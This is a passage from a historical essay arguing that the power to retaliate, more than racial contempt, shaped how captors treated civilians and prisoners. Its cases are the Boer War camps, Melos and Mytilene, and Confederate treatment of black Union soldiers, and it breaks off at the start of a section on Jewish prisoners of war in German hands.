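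Downes does not think the British intended the deaths. Another political scientist, Benjamin Valentino, calls them intentional because they were foreseeable and the policy targeted civilians. Downes answers that knowing people will die is different from wanting them to. He quotes the historian Thomas Pakenham, who wrote that Kitchener no more desired these deaths than those of wounded enemies in the Sudan or of his own soldiers in the typhoid hospitals: "He was simply not interested." In the small model given earlier, this is an army with no hatred and no concern. If Pakenham is right, Kitchener was equally indifferent to Africans, Boers and British soldiers.

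One objection to the desperation account is that Wessels dates the burning of the first Boer homestead to January 1900, before the guerrilla war and even before Roberts began his advance. But a single burning does not establish a policy, and the systematic clearances came later, as one would expect from Downes's account.

Strachan (2008), in *Victims of War*, raises a more serious difficulty. When the British invaded Zululand in 1879, they wrecked its agriculture and sacked its capital, so attacking the population that fed an enemy was already an ordinary method of colonial war. Menger found that officers of the period regarded such methods as part of knowing how to fight other races. The British may therefore have used against white farmers what they had learned in wars against Africans and Asians. If so, racial contempt contributed indirectly to the Boers' fate. Desperation still explains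 why the army turned to those methods when it did, and the Boers' weakness explains why it had so little to fear from using them.

### Whether the British despised the Boers

One reply is that the British also despised the Boers, as backward or treacherous, so contempt caused the atrocities in this war after all. Some evidence supports this. *Camps in a Time of War* compares the camps with earlier British plague and famine camps in India, which also removed people whom officials saw as "uncivilized" and unhygienic. Camp staff constantly complained about Boer dirt. Sir Alfred Milner, the High Commissioner and the most powerful civilian in South Africa, wanted to civilize the Boers, and the director of the Transvaal camps hoped that refined British nurses would improve "the people of the veld".

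But Milner planned to absorb the Boers into British colonial society, which would have made no sense if he had thought them inferior by nature. His officials' attitude was closer to what many middle-class Victorians felt about the poor at home. It seems to have hardened during the war. World History Encyclopedia dates the change to the summer of 1900, when the fighting had gone on much longer than expected. Kinsella (2008), in *Targeting Civilians in War and Killing Civilians*, reports Downes's view that leaders usually come to think of the enemy as barbarous as a war gets worse, and that this belief then helps to justify harsher measures.

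The British treatment of captured fighters is also evidence against deep contempt for the Boers. The web page *Concentration Camps* reports that the British took about 28,000 Boer men prisoner and shipped 25,630 of them overseas. An army that regarded the Boers as outside the laws of war would hardly have gone to that trouble. By contrast, Trotha told his men three years later that he expected no more male prisoners.

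Reciprocity may explain part of this. The commandos were still capturing British soldiers, and although they could not hold them, they could have shot them. Boer women and children had no comparable protection. Since the men and women belonged to the same people, contempt does not easily explain any difference in how the British treated them, but a difference in power plausibly could. The comparison is still weak evidence, because most of the men had some immunity to measles and would therefore have died at lower rates than children even under the same conditions.

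### How exposure brought the deaths down

Hobhouse visited the camps in the first half of 1901 and published her report in June. On 14 June Henry Campbell-Bannerman, the leader of the Liberal opposition, condemned the army's "methods of barbarism". In a passage that Lesniewski (2024) quotes, he spoke ironically of a policy of punishing a beaten people as cruelly as possible and burning their homes. The War Office then appointed a commission of women, led by Millicent Fawcett, to inspect the Boer camps. According to *Second Boer War concentration camps*, the commission toured the camps between August and December, confirmed everything Hobhouse had said, and asked for larger rations and more nurses immediately. In November the colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, ordered Milner to make sure officials took "all possible steps" to reduce the death rate.

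Milner brought out perhaps 50 doctors and more than 100 nurses from Britain. The camps got better latrines, cleaner water and soup kitchens for the poorest children, and Mafeking alone ordered twelve tons of disinfectant. Little of this depended on new knowledge, and much of it could have come earlier. Kreienbaum's *A Sad Fiasco* quotes a letter of December 1901 in which Milner told Chamberlain that he had realized only "six weeks or two months ago" that the deaths were going to continue, although Hobhouse's report had been out since June.

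The inquiries do not account for the whole decline. White deaths peaked in October, before Chamberlain's order and before the Fawcett Commission had finished. Deaths also peaked earliest in the camps that opened earliest, which suggests that fewer children were left who could catch measles, and by 1902 fewer new families were arriving. But the better diets followed directly from the criticism by Hobhouse, Haldane and the commission, and the gap between Bethulie and Norvals Pont suggests how many lives competent management could save.

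Kreienbaum notes that Hull thinks civilian and democratic control restrained the British army. The dates support only part of this, because civilian control did little good until the public learned what was happening. Civilians took over the white camps in February and March 1901, more than half a year before the worst month, and their first priority was to save money.

Boer families could not force these reforms by threatening anyone. The pressure came from British people who cared about the families and could hurt ministers politically by embarrassing the government. Milner had his own motive, which resembles Peeler's strategic reciprocity. The Boers were going to be British subjects, and he wanted them to accept British rule.

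### The black camps

Many of the black people in the camps had lived and worked on Boer farms that the army destroyed, and some came of their own accord because they feared the Boers. The British also brought black people in to keep them from helping the commandos. In *Konsentrasiekampe vir swart vlugtelinge in die Heidelbergdistrik gedurende die Anglo-Boereoorlog*, Pretorius and Pretorius found that columns in the second half of 1901 had orders to leave black people no food and to level their huts. Thousands were then forced into the camps.

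From June 1901 a separate Native Refugee Department ran the black camps. Its head, Major de Lotbinière, described supplying labour to the army as the foundation of the whole scheme, according to South African History Online. A man who took army work earned a shilling a day and rations, and his family could buy a bag of maize for 7s 6d, while a man who refused paid 18s or more. In May 1901 a telegram to camps in the former Orange Free State had read, "Natives refusing work are to be cut off rations." Later that month the authorities barred families from accompanying men sent from Heilbron to work elsewhere. Boer civilians could take paid jobs in the camps, but Benneyworth finds that the British did not compel them to work.

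Food shows the difference most clearly. At first, the Transvaal camps set a meatless ration for white families whose men were still fighting. Many superintendents refused to impose it, and the administration dropped it within a month. Black inmates often had no meat in their rations either, and there is no sign that superintendents refused on their behalf. Stanley warns against reading too much into the lower cost of black rations, since officials were partly trying to match a traditional diet and expected people to grow some of their own food. Even so, van Heyningen judges that both food and shelter were far worse in the black camps.

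The Fawcett Commission's task was to inspect the Boer camps and find out why white children were dying. At Heidelberg, where the black camp stood on the same farm as the white one, the commission noted with approval that "small black boys" cleaned the white camp's latrines well. It also recorded that black servants living among the Boers received no rations.

Reform reached some black camps. At Heidelberg, Pretorius and Pretorius found that medical care improved after the new department took over and that the death rate fell below that of the white camp. The army had a practical reason to keep these people alive, since it employed more than 13,000 workers from the camps by April 1902. But across the whole system, black deaths peaked in December 1901, two months after white deaths. Reform may have been slower in the black camps, or those camps may just have filled up later. In the former Orange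 Free State, the number of people the department had on record doubled between August and December.

The white camps are good evidence that civilians can die in very large numbers even when their captors feel no racial contempt for them. The British army wanted to end the war and took little interest in the families it had made homeless, and that was enough to cause the deaths. This is evidence only about death by neglect, and does not show that the same army would have driven Boer families into a desert or shot them at water holes. Race most clearly affected the response once people were dying. The deaths of white families led to a public scandal and a commission of inquiry, while black families were put under a department whose first task was to find labourers for the army.

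## Melos, 416 BC, and Athens, 404 BC: power without racial contempt

In the winter of 416–415 BC, an Athenian force took the city of Melos, on a small island in the Aegean Sea, after a siege. It put to death all the grown men it captured and sold the women and children as slaves. This killing was deliberate, whereas the Boer families died of neglect in camps that nobody had set up to kill them. Both the Athenians and the Melians were Greeks. Lanni (2008) points out in *The Laws of War in Ancient Greece* that the Greek city-states shared a language, worshipped the same gods, took their moral examples from Homer and met at common festivals. Melos was a colony of Sparta, Athens's enemy in the Peloponnesian War (431–404 BC), so its people were Dorian Greeks while the Athenians were Ionians, but both groups were equally Greek and the same customs of war applied to them.

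Lanni finds that those customs protected temples, priests, heralds, festivals and the burial of the dead, mostly for religious reasons. No rule protected noncombatants. A victor could kill the men of a captured city and enslave everyone else, or let the inhabitants leave with little more than their clothes. The limits seem to have been even looser against non-Greeks, whom the Greeks called barbarians. So Athens chose the harshest option open to any Greek victor, and did not deny the Melians a protection that other Greeks had. Other cities sometimes did the same. *Urbicide in the Ancient Greek World, 480–330 bce* (2023), a chapter in *The Cambridge World History of Genocide*, describes the destruction of Greek cities in this period as extreme but not as rare as one might have hoped.

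### The argument at Melos

Unlike the other islands, Melos had refused to join the Athenian empire. It was neutral at first and became openly hostile after the Athenians plundered its land. In 416 Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,400 soldiers, some of them from its allies. The generals sent envoys to negotiate before attacking. The Melian leaders would not let the envoys speak to the people, so the two sides met in private. The Athenian historian Thucydides wrote his account of the meeting as a dialogue, which Fordham University reprints in English.

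The envoys begin by declining to argue that Athens earned its empire by defeating Persia, or that Melos has wronged it. They say right is in question only between equals in power, "while the strong do what they can and the weak ...". Hume's passage on creatures too weak to resist makes a similar claim about justice.

The envoys will discuss only interest, so the Melians argue that fairness is in Athens's interest. They call it a common protection that Athens may need one day, because its fall would bring the heaviest vengeance. The envoys reply that they accept the risk. They think a defeated Athens would have less to fear from Sparta than from subjects who rose up and overpowered their rulers.

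The Melians then ask to stay neutral. The envoys refuse, because Athens's subjects would take friendship with Melos as a sign of weakness. The subjects believe that states stay independent because they are strong, and that Athens leaves them alone out of fear. The envoys add that subduing the Melians matters all the more because they are islanders and weaker than others. Their weakness thus raises the gain from an attack, since a naval empire that cannot subdue even a small island looks feeble to everyone else it rules. The small model given earlier covers only the other danger of weakness, which is that it removes the threat of retaliation.

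The Melians object that Athens will frighten the remaining neutrals into joining its enemies. The envoys answer that they worry less about mainland states than about islanders and discontented subjects. The Melians also trust the gods to favour a just cause and Sparta to help its own colonists. The envoys reply that gods and men alike rule wherever they can, so they expect no trouble from the gods. They also doubt that the cautious Spartans will cross a sea that Athens controls, and Sparta did not send help.

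The envoys never claim that the Melians are an inferior kind of people. They mock the Melians' hopes as naive, and they advise states to be moderate towards their "inferiors", but by this they mean weaker states. Their argument from nature requires the two peoples to be alike, since they say that the Melians, "having the same power as we have", would behave in the same way. But someone who justifies conquest by race has to claim that the conquered could never have been the conquerors.

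### Why the Athenians killed the men

The dialogue explains why Athens wanted Melos to submit, but not why it killed people who had surrendered. The envoys had offered to let the Melians keep their land if they became allies and paid tribute, and had said that Athens would gain by not destroying them. Weakness alone therefore did not cause the Melians' deaths, since they could have survived by giving up their independence.

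They held out for months instead, and twice captured part of the Athenian siege lines. They surrendered unconditionally after traitors inside the city helped to bring it down. The dead were few by the standards of modern wars. According to History Today's *Might and Right*, the Athenians killed most of about 500 adults. Thucydides gives no reason for the killing. The reference article *Athens and Melos* infers from the logic of the dialogue that it was meant to deter resistance elsewhere. That is plausible, because threats lose their force if they are never carried out. Athens may also have wanted the land, since it later sent 500 colonists to the island. Desperation, which Downes thought drove the British in South Africa, is a poor explanation here, because the attack came during a general peace and *Athens and Melos* attributes it to imperial expansion.

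The main weakness of this evidence is that Thucydides composed the speeches. He was in exile at the time and did not hear the talks, and the real envoys may have been less candid. The dialogue is therefore better treated as evidence of how a well-informed Athenian of the time understood his city's policy than as a record of what the envoys said. Thucydides could explain that policy without supposing that the Melians were inferior.

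Xenophon, another Athenian of the period, was less inclined to see cold calculation. In his history, *Hellenica*, he wrote that the Athenians had harmed the people of small states "not in retaliation, but in wantonness". The Greek word is *hubris*, which suggests an insolent pleasure in treating others as if they did not count. If Xenophon was right, the Athenians did feel a kind of contempt for the Melians, but it came from being stronger and required no belief about the Melians' descent. The case of Melos therefore leaves open the possibility that domination itself causes contempt.

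The Greeks also despised slaves. In *Stratagems*, a much later collection of military tricks, Polyaenus tells of a commander named Theron who offered to lead 300 slaves out to bury his city's dead within reach of the enemy. He told the citizens that losing one citizen and 300 slaves would not hurt the city much. They agreed, and Theron persuaded the slaves to revolt and seized the city. The story may be an invention, but Polyaenus evidently expected readers to find the citizens' attitude believable. The women and children of Melos joined this despised class when the Athenians sold them. But they became slaves only because they had lost a war, as any free Greek might, so contempt for slaves cannot explain why Athens attacked them.

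### Mercy from interest at Mytilene

Eleven years earlier, in 427 BC, the Athenians had nearly done the same to a much larger city. Mytilene, on the island of Lesbos, was a privileged ally with its own fleet but revolted with Spartan encouragement. When it surrendered, the Athenian assembly voted in anger to kill all its adult men and enslave the women and children, and sent a ship with the order. The next day many citizens felt the decision was horribly cruel, and the assembly met again. Thucydides gives two of the speeches in *The Mitylenian Debate, from Peloponnesian War 3, 36-50*.

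Cleon, who had proposed the killing, defended it as both just and in Athens' interest. He told the Athenians that their empire was a despotism over unwilling subjects, held together only by strength, and that they owed pity only to those who could return it. But he also urged them to remember how they had felt when they were in danger and to pay the Mytilenians back. Unlike the envoys at Melos, who disclaimed any grievance, he presented the violence as deserved punishment. He argued that Athens had honoured the Mytilenians more than its other allies, which made their revolt worse. Evidently, a people can arouse murderous anger without anyone thinking them a lower race.

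Diodotus opposed him and refused to argue from justice or pity. Even if the Mytilenians were guilty, he said, he would not advise killing them unless it was useful, and he thought it would harm Athens. He argued that the death penalty deters rebels poorly because nobody rebels without expecting to succeed. A rebel city that can hope for terms will surrender while it still has money to pay tribute, but one that expects a massacre will hold out to the end, leaving Athens with the cost of a long siege and a ruined city. He added that the common people in most cities favoured Athens over their own aristocrats. If Athens killed the commoners of Mytilene, who had forced the surrender once they had weapons, commoners elsewhere would side with the aristocrats next time.

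Diodotus narrowly won the show of hands. A second ship set out about a day and a night behind the first, and its crew ate at the oars and slept in turns. It arrived just after the Athenian commander had read the order and before he could carry it out. On Cleon's motion, the Athenians still executed more than a thousand men they considered the leaders of the revolt.

Both remorse and self-interest helped save the rest. The assembly would not have met again without the remorse of the day before, and Thucydides writes that the first ship's crew did not hurry on so horrid an errand. Lanni takes the reversal as a sign that ordinary Athenians had moral qualms about a right that custom gave them. Diodotus may have had them too. Early in his speech he complains that the Athenians are so suspicious that even a man with good advice must lie to be believed. His indifference to pity could be such a lie,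 meant to win over voters who had heard Cleon call pity a weakness. Concern seems to have reopened the question, and Diodotus's argument from self-interest then gave hesitant voters a respectable reason to change their minds.

The debate also makes the strategic case for the massacre at Melos look weaker. By Diodotus's reasoning, killing the Melians after they had surrendered gave the next besieged city a reason not to surrender. Athens may have cared less about this at Melos because it had less to lose there than on Lesbos. On Lesbos it gave 2,700 plots of land to Athenian citizens, and the Lesbians stayed to farm them at a rent of two minae a year each, a total of 5,400 minae (90 talents). Athens had once demanded a tribute of 15 talents from Melos and never received it. Either way, self-interest alone did not settle what Athens should do, because the Athenians still had to judge whether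 terror or leniency would keep their subjects quiet, and they judged differently in the two cases.

### Athens at the mercy of its enemies

In 405 BC the Spartan admiral Lysander captured almost the whole Athenian fleet, and Athens could no longer import food. Xenophon writes that nobody in Athens slept the night the news arrived, because the Athenians expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and several other Greek peoples. The Melians had warned them of such vengeance. Lysander gathered as many surviving Melians as he could and gave them back their island, then blockaded Athens until its people were dying of hunger.

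When the Athenians finally sent envoys with full powers to make peace, Sparta called an assembly of its allies. Corinth and Thebes in particular urged it to destroy Athens, and many other Greeks agreed. According to Xenophon, the Spartans answered that they would not enslave a Greek city that had done great service when Greece was in its greatest danger, during the Persian invasions earlier in the century. They spared the Athenians and their city, but required them to pull down the long walls and the walls of their port, give up all but twelve ships, take back their exiles and follow Sparta in war.

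Xenophon had reason to report a flattering motive, since he was a friend of Sparta and lived for years under its protection. An earlier case also suggests that gratitude was not the whole explanation. In 427, the year of the Mytilene debate, the Spartans took the small city of Plataea after promising its defenders a fair trial. Lanni describes the trial as a sham, in which the judges asked only whether the prisoners had helped Sparta in the present war. The Spartans then killed about 200 of the Plataeans, even though Plataea, like Athens, had fought the Persians. Thucydides thought the Spartans had acted mainly to please Thebes, a useful ally at the time.

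By 404 the Spartans had less reason to please Thebes and more reason to fear it. Polyaenus reports that Lysander argued against destroying Athens because this would make neighbouring Thebes stronger and more dangerous to Sparta, while a loyal Athens under rulers chosen by Sparta could keep watch on the Thebans. Polyaenus wrote more than five centuries later, but the reasoning he gives Lysander fits what followed, since Sparta was at war with Thebes within ten years. Some modern historians think distrust of Thebes was Sparta's main reason for sparing Athens. Xenophon writes that when Spartans came to Athens in 370 BC for help against the Thebans, their strongest argument was that Thebes had wanted to destroy the city and Sparta had refused.

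The victors were not generally merciful. Only months before, according to Plutarch's *Life of Lysander*, a council of Sparta's allies had condemned 3,000 Athenian prisoners to death. Lysander asked their general, Philocles, what he deserved for the advice he had given Athens about how to treat other Greeks. Philocles told him to do as victor what he would have suffered if he had lost. Plutarch also tells a story that the allied leaders gave up on razing Athens after a singer at a banquet performed a chorus by Euripides, because they felt it would be cruel to destroy a city that produced such poets. The story is probably too neat to be true. But in both this story and the reply that Xenophon reports, the victors show something close to the opposite of contempt for the Athenians, and that respect may have made it easier for Sparta to reach a decision that also suited it.

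In 404 Athens was starving and could not resist Sparta, Corinth or Thebes. None of them regarded the Athenians as a lower race, and none had much to fear from them if they destroyed the city. Thebes wanted it destroyed, and in Plutarch's account a Theban proposed leaving the land for sheep to graze. Sparta preferred an obedient Athens. The victors' different interests can explain this disagreement, but differences in power and racial contempt cannot. At Melos, a strategic motive and the absence of anyone able to punish Athens were probably enough to cause a massacre without any racial ideology. A strategic motive also helped to save the equally helpless Athenians in 404, who survived largely because they could still be useful to Sparta. The Melians might have been useful to Athens in the same way if they had agreed to pay tribute.

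## Black Union soldiers, 1863–1865: despised prisoners with a government that could retaliate

The Athenians of 404 BC were helpless before enemies who mostly respected them. Black soldiers in the American Civil War (1861–1865) were in nearly the opposite position. The Confederacy, formed by slaveholding states that had broken away from the United States, treated them as an inferior race and as property in revolt. But they served in the army of the United States, known as the Union, which held tens of thousands of Confederate prisoners and could retaliate against them if the Confederacy mistreated Union soldiers.

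### Confederate policy and the doctrine behind it

In November 1862 a Confederate raiding party captured four black men in Union uniform on an island off Georgia, and the local general asked permission to execute them. The secretary of war, James Seddon, replied that "slaves in flagrant rebellion" were subject to death and had no claim to the rules of war, according to the historian Lorien Foote's *A Confederate Concession* in The Civil War Monitor. Seddon told his officers to execute these men, and any others they captured in the same circumstances, without trial.

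In December 1862 President Jefferson Davis ordered the army to hand captured slaves, and the white officers serving with them, to state governors for trial under laws that punished insurrection with death. On 1 May 1863 the Confederate Congress assigned the officers to military courts instead, which could also sentence them to death. It left black soldiers, including men born free in the North, to the states.

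The Confederate Congress had just rejected Davis's more drastic proposal to try as criminals all Union officers captured in the states covered by Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation. A Senate committee objected that soldiers of an invading army were public enemies and were not bound by local criminal law. That argument did not depend on a soldier's colour, but Congress did not apply it to black soldiers.

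The doctrine combined a belief about race with a claim to property. Lane (2026), in *Harsh Confinement*, a review of W. Fitzhugh Brundage's new history of Civil War prisons, quotes a Virginia newspaper's claim that if the South treated black captives as the equals of white ones, "the very foundation of slavery would be fatally wounded". So the Confederates had much to lose by giving up their contempt, or at least by acting as if they had given it up.

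Confederates also had a reason to keep black captives alive, because they claimed them as property. Caroline Newhall, who studied these prisoners at the University of Virginia's Nau Center, thinks the demand for slave labour helps to explain why black prisoners survived. She found that by the end of 1864, enslaved men whom the Confederate government took for war work in Virginia were valued at $4,000 to $6,000 each, in an inflated currency.

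### Lincoln's order and the prisoners in Charleston

In July 1863 Confederate troops near Charleston, South Carolina, captured more than 80 men of the 54th Massachusetts, a black regiment raised in the North. On 30 July President Abraham Lincoln issued an order of retaliation, *Order by the President*, which committed the government to "give the same protection to all its soldiers". For every Union soldier the enemy killed in violation of the laws of war, the Union would execute a Confederate prisoner. For every one the enemy enslaved, it would put a Confederate prisoner to hard labour until the Union soldier was freed and treated as a prisoner of war.

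The government acted on the order within days, though on a tiny scale. It had no official list of the captured men of the 54th, but it had the names of three free black sailors from New York, who had sent a letter out of the Charleston jail. On 8 August the Union secretary of war, Edwin Stanton, ordered three prisoners from South Carolina held in close confinement as hostages for the sailors. A clerk in the Confederate War Department had noted this by 13 August.

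Foote shows how quickly the Confederates became cautious. On 1 August Seddon ordered the army to give the free black prisoners to the governor of South Carolina, who wanted to try them. Seddon then advised the governor to hold no trials, or to suspend any sentence. The regional commander's chief of staff warned Charleston that if the prisoners were killed or enslaved, the Confederate army would face retaliation. The governor still tried four men alleged to be former slaves, but the court decided it had no jurisdiction over enemy soldiers. By 25 August the Confederate negotiator on exchanges was telling his Union counterpart that his side would make exceptions for free black men.

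A year later Seddon made the change explicit. He told state governors to regard free black captives as prisoners of war and to treat them like white ones "except in some trivial particulars indicative of inferior consideration". His instruction is unusually direct evidence that captors can treat prisoners better while still despising them as much as before. Some of the differences in treatment were serious. At Andersonville, the Confederate prison in Georgia, guards put black prisoners to manual labour, whipped some of them and left their wounds untreated. But black prisoners died there at nearly the same rate as white ones (31 per cent, against 29 per cent of all prisoners).

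Fear of retaliation was one of several reasons for the concession. Foote also mentions worries about foreign opinion and a dispute inside the Confederate War Department, where two senior lawyers thought Northern states had every right to enlist their own black citizens. These doubts probably made it easier to give way. But legal objections had not stopped Congress from passing the law in May, and Seddon was still carrying it out on 1 August.

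Former slaves gained much less. Newhall, whom Foote cites, identified at least 2,323 black captives, of whom the Confederate military enslaved 1,900. Probably 686 black soldiers died in captivity, a death rate twice that of white prisoners. Applied strictly, Lincoln's order would have put about 1,900 Confederates to hard labour, but nothing on that scale happened. The Union seems to have pressed its threat less firmly here, and the Confederates seem to have cared more about the issue, so it is hard to tell which made the threat fail.

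### The end of prisoner exchanges

The Union could also retaliate by stopping prisoner exchanges. Until 1863 the two sides regularly exchanged prisoners under an agreement called the Dix-Hill Cartel, so most captives could expect a fairly short stay. Large-scale exchanges had mostly ended by August 1863 because the Confederates would not include black soldiers. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant, now commanding all the Union armies, demanded that there be "no distinction whatever" between white and black prisoners, according to the National Park Service's *Prisoner Exchanges Halted*. Seddon refused, and added that the Confederates "ought never to be inconvenienced" with white officers of black troops as prisoners, which sounds like a hint to kill them on the battlefield.

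Most of the soldiers who died because exchanges ended were white. About 30,000 Union prisoners died during the war, some 13,000 of them at Andersonville, as did about 26,000 Confederate prisoners. Overcrowded camps and long imprisonment caused many of these deaths, though not all the deaths followed from the end of exchanges. Northern Democrats attacked Lincoln over the policy in the 1864 election, and the poet Walt Whitman called it crueller than anything the secessionists had done.

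Prisoner exchanges stopped in July 1863 over the treatment of black prisoners, according to the National Park Service. Some people have said that Grant's real aim was attrition, since the Confederacy needed its captured men back more than the Union did. Grant did make a remark of this kind, but in August 1864, thirteen months after the exchanges had stopped, so attrition doesn't explain why they stopped. Military advantage may still have made the Union more willing to keep refusing exchanges.

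The Confederates could have recovered tens of thousands of soldiers in return for a few thousand black prisoners. In October 1864 Robert E. Lee, their leading general, offered to exchange captives of any colour except "negroes belonging to our citizens", and Grant turned him down. Lane regards this as racial doctrine overriding self-interest. The refusal did hurt the war effort, but the Confederates were fighting to keep slavery, and they believed that this concession would undermine it. In the small model, they valued g, the gain from violating the limit, so highly that even very damaging retaliation did not deter them. They began to exchange free black soldiers in February 1865 but, with few exceptions, never exchanged former slaves.

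### Dutch Gap, October 1864

Retaliation succeeded most clearly outside Richmond, the Confederate capital, where it took eight days. The letters about it are in the *Official Records*, the United States War Department's edition of both sides' papers. On 12 October 1864 the Union general Benjamin Butler took sworn statements from Confederate deserters. One deserter said he had seen 75 to 80 black prisoners in Union uniform digging fortifications since 6 October (series II, volume VII). A soldier said in a second statement that he had fetched about 82 black prisoners from Richmond's Libby Prison for the same work. The Union side said the men were working under fire.

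Butler wrote the same day to Robert Ould, the Confederate commissioner of exchange. He put the number of black prisoners at 110 and announced that he was sending an equal number of Confederate prisoners to dig a canal at Dutch Gap, on the James River. He said he would keep adding more "until this practice is stopped". He wanted to use men of the Virginia reserves, whose units were in charge of the black prisoners. Grant approved but told Butler to be certain of the facts first, and said he would not use prisoners this way unless the enemy was doing it.

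Butler's retaliation order copied the treatment the witnesses had described. The Confederates at Dutch Gap got the same daily ration of a pound of flour and a third of a pound of bacon, and worked the same ten hours. An officer was to read them the order so that they would know the reason. The place was dangerous. On 13 October a Union artillery captain there reported that the enemy had fired "quite constantly during the night". When black Union soldiers began the canal in August, Butler had offered them extra pay for the danger, according to Beyond the Crater's *Dutch Gap Canal*.

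Lee replied to Grant on 19 October that the Confederacy regarded black captives as prisoners of war, and required no labour from them, unless someone identified them as the property of its citizens or residents. Slaves who had joined the Union army, he wrote, were in "a different position". Foote reports that Lee called any use of free black soldiers on the fortifications a mistake, made without the War Department's approval. Grant concluded on 20 October that the Confederates had withdrawn the prisoners of war from the trenches, and told Butler that "it becomes incumbent on us" to do the same. That night Butler ordered the prisoners at Dutch Gap sent to an ordinary prison camp.

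Lee must have found it easier to give way because he did not have to abandon the doctrine. Butler had also put Confederates to work in response to a separate practice. Confederates at a camp near Richmond were inviting slaveholders to claim black captives, some of whom Butler believed were Union soldiers. Lee defended the right to return slaves to their owners. In a note on the correspondence, Seddon wrote that the disagreement over recaptured slaves remained but did not need to be pressed for the present. Davis added that if Grant carried out his threat on that point, the Confederates would retaliate "in kind and with full measure", and that the outcome had removed the need to put Union prisoners in a similar position. A few more days of delay might therefore have produced a second round of retaliation instead of a settlement.

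### Fort Pillow

Six months before Dutch Gap, about 1,500 Confederates under Nathan Bedford Forrest stormed Fort Pillow, on the Mississippi in Tennessee. Roughly 600 Union soldiers held it, about half of them black and half white Tennesseans. The attackers kept killing after resistance had stopped. A Confederate sergeant, Achilles Clark, wrote that black soldiers fell on their knees and screamed for mercy, and that his comrades ordered them to their feet and then shot them. US Deadly Events' *1864 — Apr 12/13, massacre, Confederates kill captives, esp. black, Fort Pillow* reprints his letter.

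According to American Heritage, at least 277 of 585 Union soldiers died, including 64 per cent of the black soldiers and 31 per cent of the white ones. House Divided gives a lower total of 221. American Battlefield Trust's *The Most Terrible Ordeal of My Life* counts 14 killed on Forrest's side. The Union totals include both men who died in the battle and men the Confederates killed afterwards, so they don't measure the massacre exactly. Still, so large a gap between the black and white death rates is hard to explain without race. The white death rate was also very high. Forrest's men regarded the white Tennesseans as turncoats, and Clark thought they "fared but little better".

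Other killings followed the same pattern. At Olustee in Florida, in February 1864, Confederate soldiers murdered wounded black men until their officers stopped them and sent the survivors to prison camps under the new policy. HistoryNet quotes a Mississippi soldier, David Holt, who recalled after the Battle of the Crater in July that the sight of black men in uniform with guns was more than he could stand, and that "fury had taken possession" of him. Holt's account fits moral violence better than a calculation of gains and losses.

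Lincoln spoke about Fort Pillow six days after the attack. He said the government did not yet know what had happened and that killing prisoners on an assumption might be "too cruel a mistake", but he promised retribution if an inquiry proved the massacre. On 3 May he told his cabinet that the facts were now quite certain and asked for written advice, which Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Fort Pillow* reprints.

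Stanton and the Treasury secretary, Salmon Chase, wanted to hold Confederate officers as hostages, and Chase would have executed them if the Confederates did not disown the massacre. Both thought ordinary soldiers would make poor hostages because the Confederate leaders cared too little about them. The attorney general, Edward Bates, advised Lincoln to demand the surrender of Forrest and his deputy, and to make no threat he was not determined to carry out.

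The postmaster general, Montgomery Blair, made the best argument against executions. He wrote that a threat to kill prisoners would be proper if it could still prevent the crime. After the crime, killing men who had taken no part in it would lead the Confederates to shoot an equal number of Union prisoners, "and so on till all are shot on both sides". His argument is weaker than it looks, because governments punish past acts partly to make future threats believable. But he was right that the Confederates held enough prisoners to do the same.

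Lincoln drafted instructions to set aside Confederate officers as hostages and demand assurance by 1 July that there would be no more massacres. He never completed them, and the Union executed nobody for Fort Pillow. Lincoln told the black abolitionist Frederick Douglass that once retaliation began "there was no telling where" it would end.

Other Union commanders were less hesitant when the victims were foragers. In a diary reprinted by Civil War Notebook, the Illinois soldier Charles Wills wrote that a general in South Carolina shot four prisoners after someone killed four of his men. Theodore Hodgkins, a black New Yorker, had already complained to Stanton that Confederates had murdered black soldiers "again and again", and asked him to name a single instance of retaliation. He wanted the government to shoot an equal number of prisoners and explain afterwards.

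### Why policy was easier to change than killing in battle

Confederate contempt changed very little between 1863 and 1865. Treatment improved mainly where the Union could trace an act to someone in authority and credibly threaten retaliation. Lee could order black prisoners out of a trench and certify that they had gone, and Grant could then send his Confederate hostages back to their camp, so neither side had to trust the other for long. But nobody could certify in advance that troops would spare black soldiers in the next assault. Morrow found the same difference between violations by states and by individual soldiers in later wars.

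We can add this to the small model by multiplying r by q, the chance that the victims' government can prove who was responsible and respond. In the earlier table, an army that hated its enemy held back only if r was at least 0.78. Suppose r is 0.8. If the government traces every violation (q = 1), the army expects retaliation worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 per period, slightly more than its gain of 7, so it holds back. If the government can trace only half of them (q = 0.5), the expected retaliation falls to 3.6 and the army commits the violations.

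Even that is too optimistic for a battlefield, because the model treats the army as one decision-maker. A soldier who shot a kneeling man at Fort Pillow took his revenge at once, while any retaliation would probably have fallen on strangers in a Northern prison. His officers had more reason to stop him, but they could do so only if they wanted to and could regain control of their men. Lincoln did not execute hostages in May 1864, so we do not know whether doing so would have made Confederate officers try harder to stop the killing of prisoners at the Crater.

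Before Lincoln issued his order, some Confederate commanders already saw a difference between executing black prisoners and taking none. On 13 June 1863 Edmund Kirby Smith, who commanded west of the Mississippi, wrote to General Richard Taylor about a report that Taylor's men had captured armed black soldiers (*Official Records*, series II, volume VI). He hoped that the report was false and that the officers concerned had seen "the propriety of giving no quarter", which would spare everyone "a disagreeable dilemma". His headquarters warned in another letter that day that if the army executed black prisoners, "it would certainly provoke retaliation". The threat of retaliation may therefore have saved some prisoners from official execution while giving commanders a reason to prefer that their men take no prisoners.

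Grant had heard that Taylor's troops hanged a white captain and several black soldiers after a fight at Milliken's Bend in Louisiana. He wrote to Taylor on 22 June that he felt no inclination to retaliate for the acts of "irresponsible persons". The fuller text of the letter, in US Genealogy Express, shows that he would retaliate only if killing prisoners was a general's policy. Taylor replied on 27 June, denying the hangings and assuring Grant that he would have punished anyone responsible. Two weeks before this reply, Kirby Smith's headquarters had instructed Taylor to show black soldiers no quarter.

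## Jewish prisoners of war in German hands, 1939–1945

Germany captured about 200,000 Jewish soldiers during the Second World War. Nazi doctrine placed them all in the same hated race, which Germany was murdering across Europe from 1941. Yet most Jewish prisoners from Western armies went home alive, while the Germans killed nearly all of those from the Soviet army. Since the hatred was the same, it cannot explain the difference. Like the black soldiers of the Union, these men had governments behind them, but those governments varied in what they could do for their soldiers and in how much they cared to do it.

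### Whose uniform the prisoner wore

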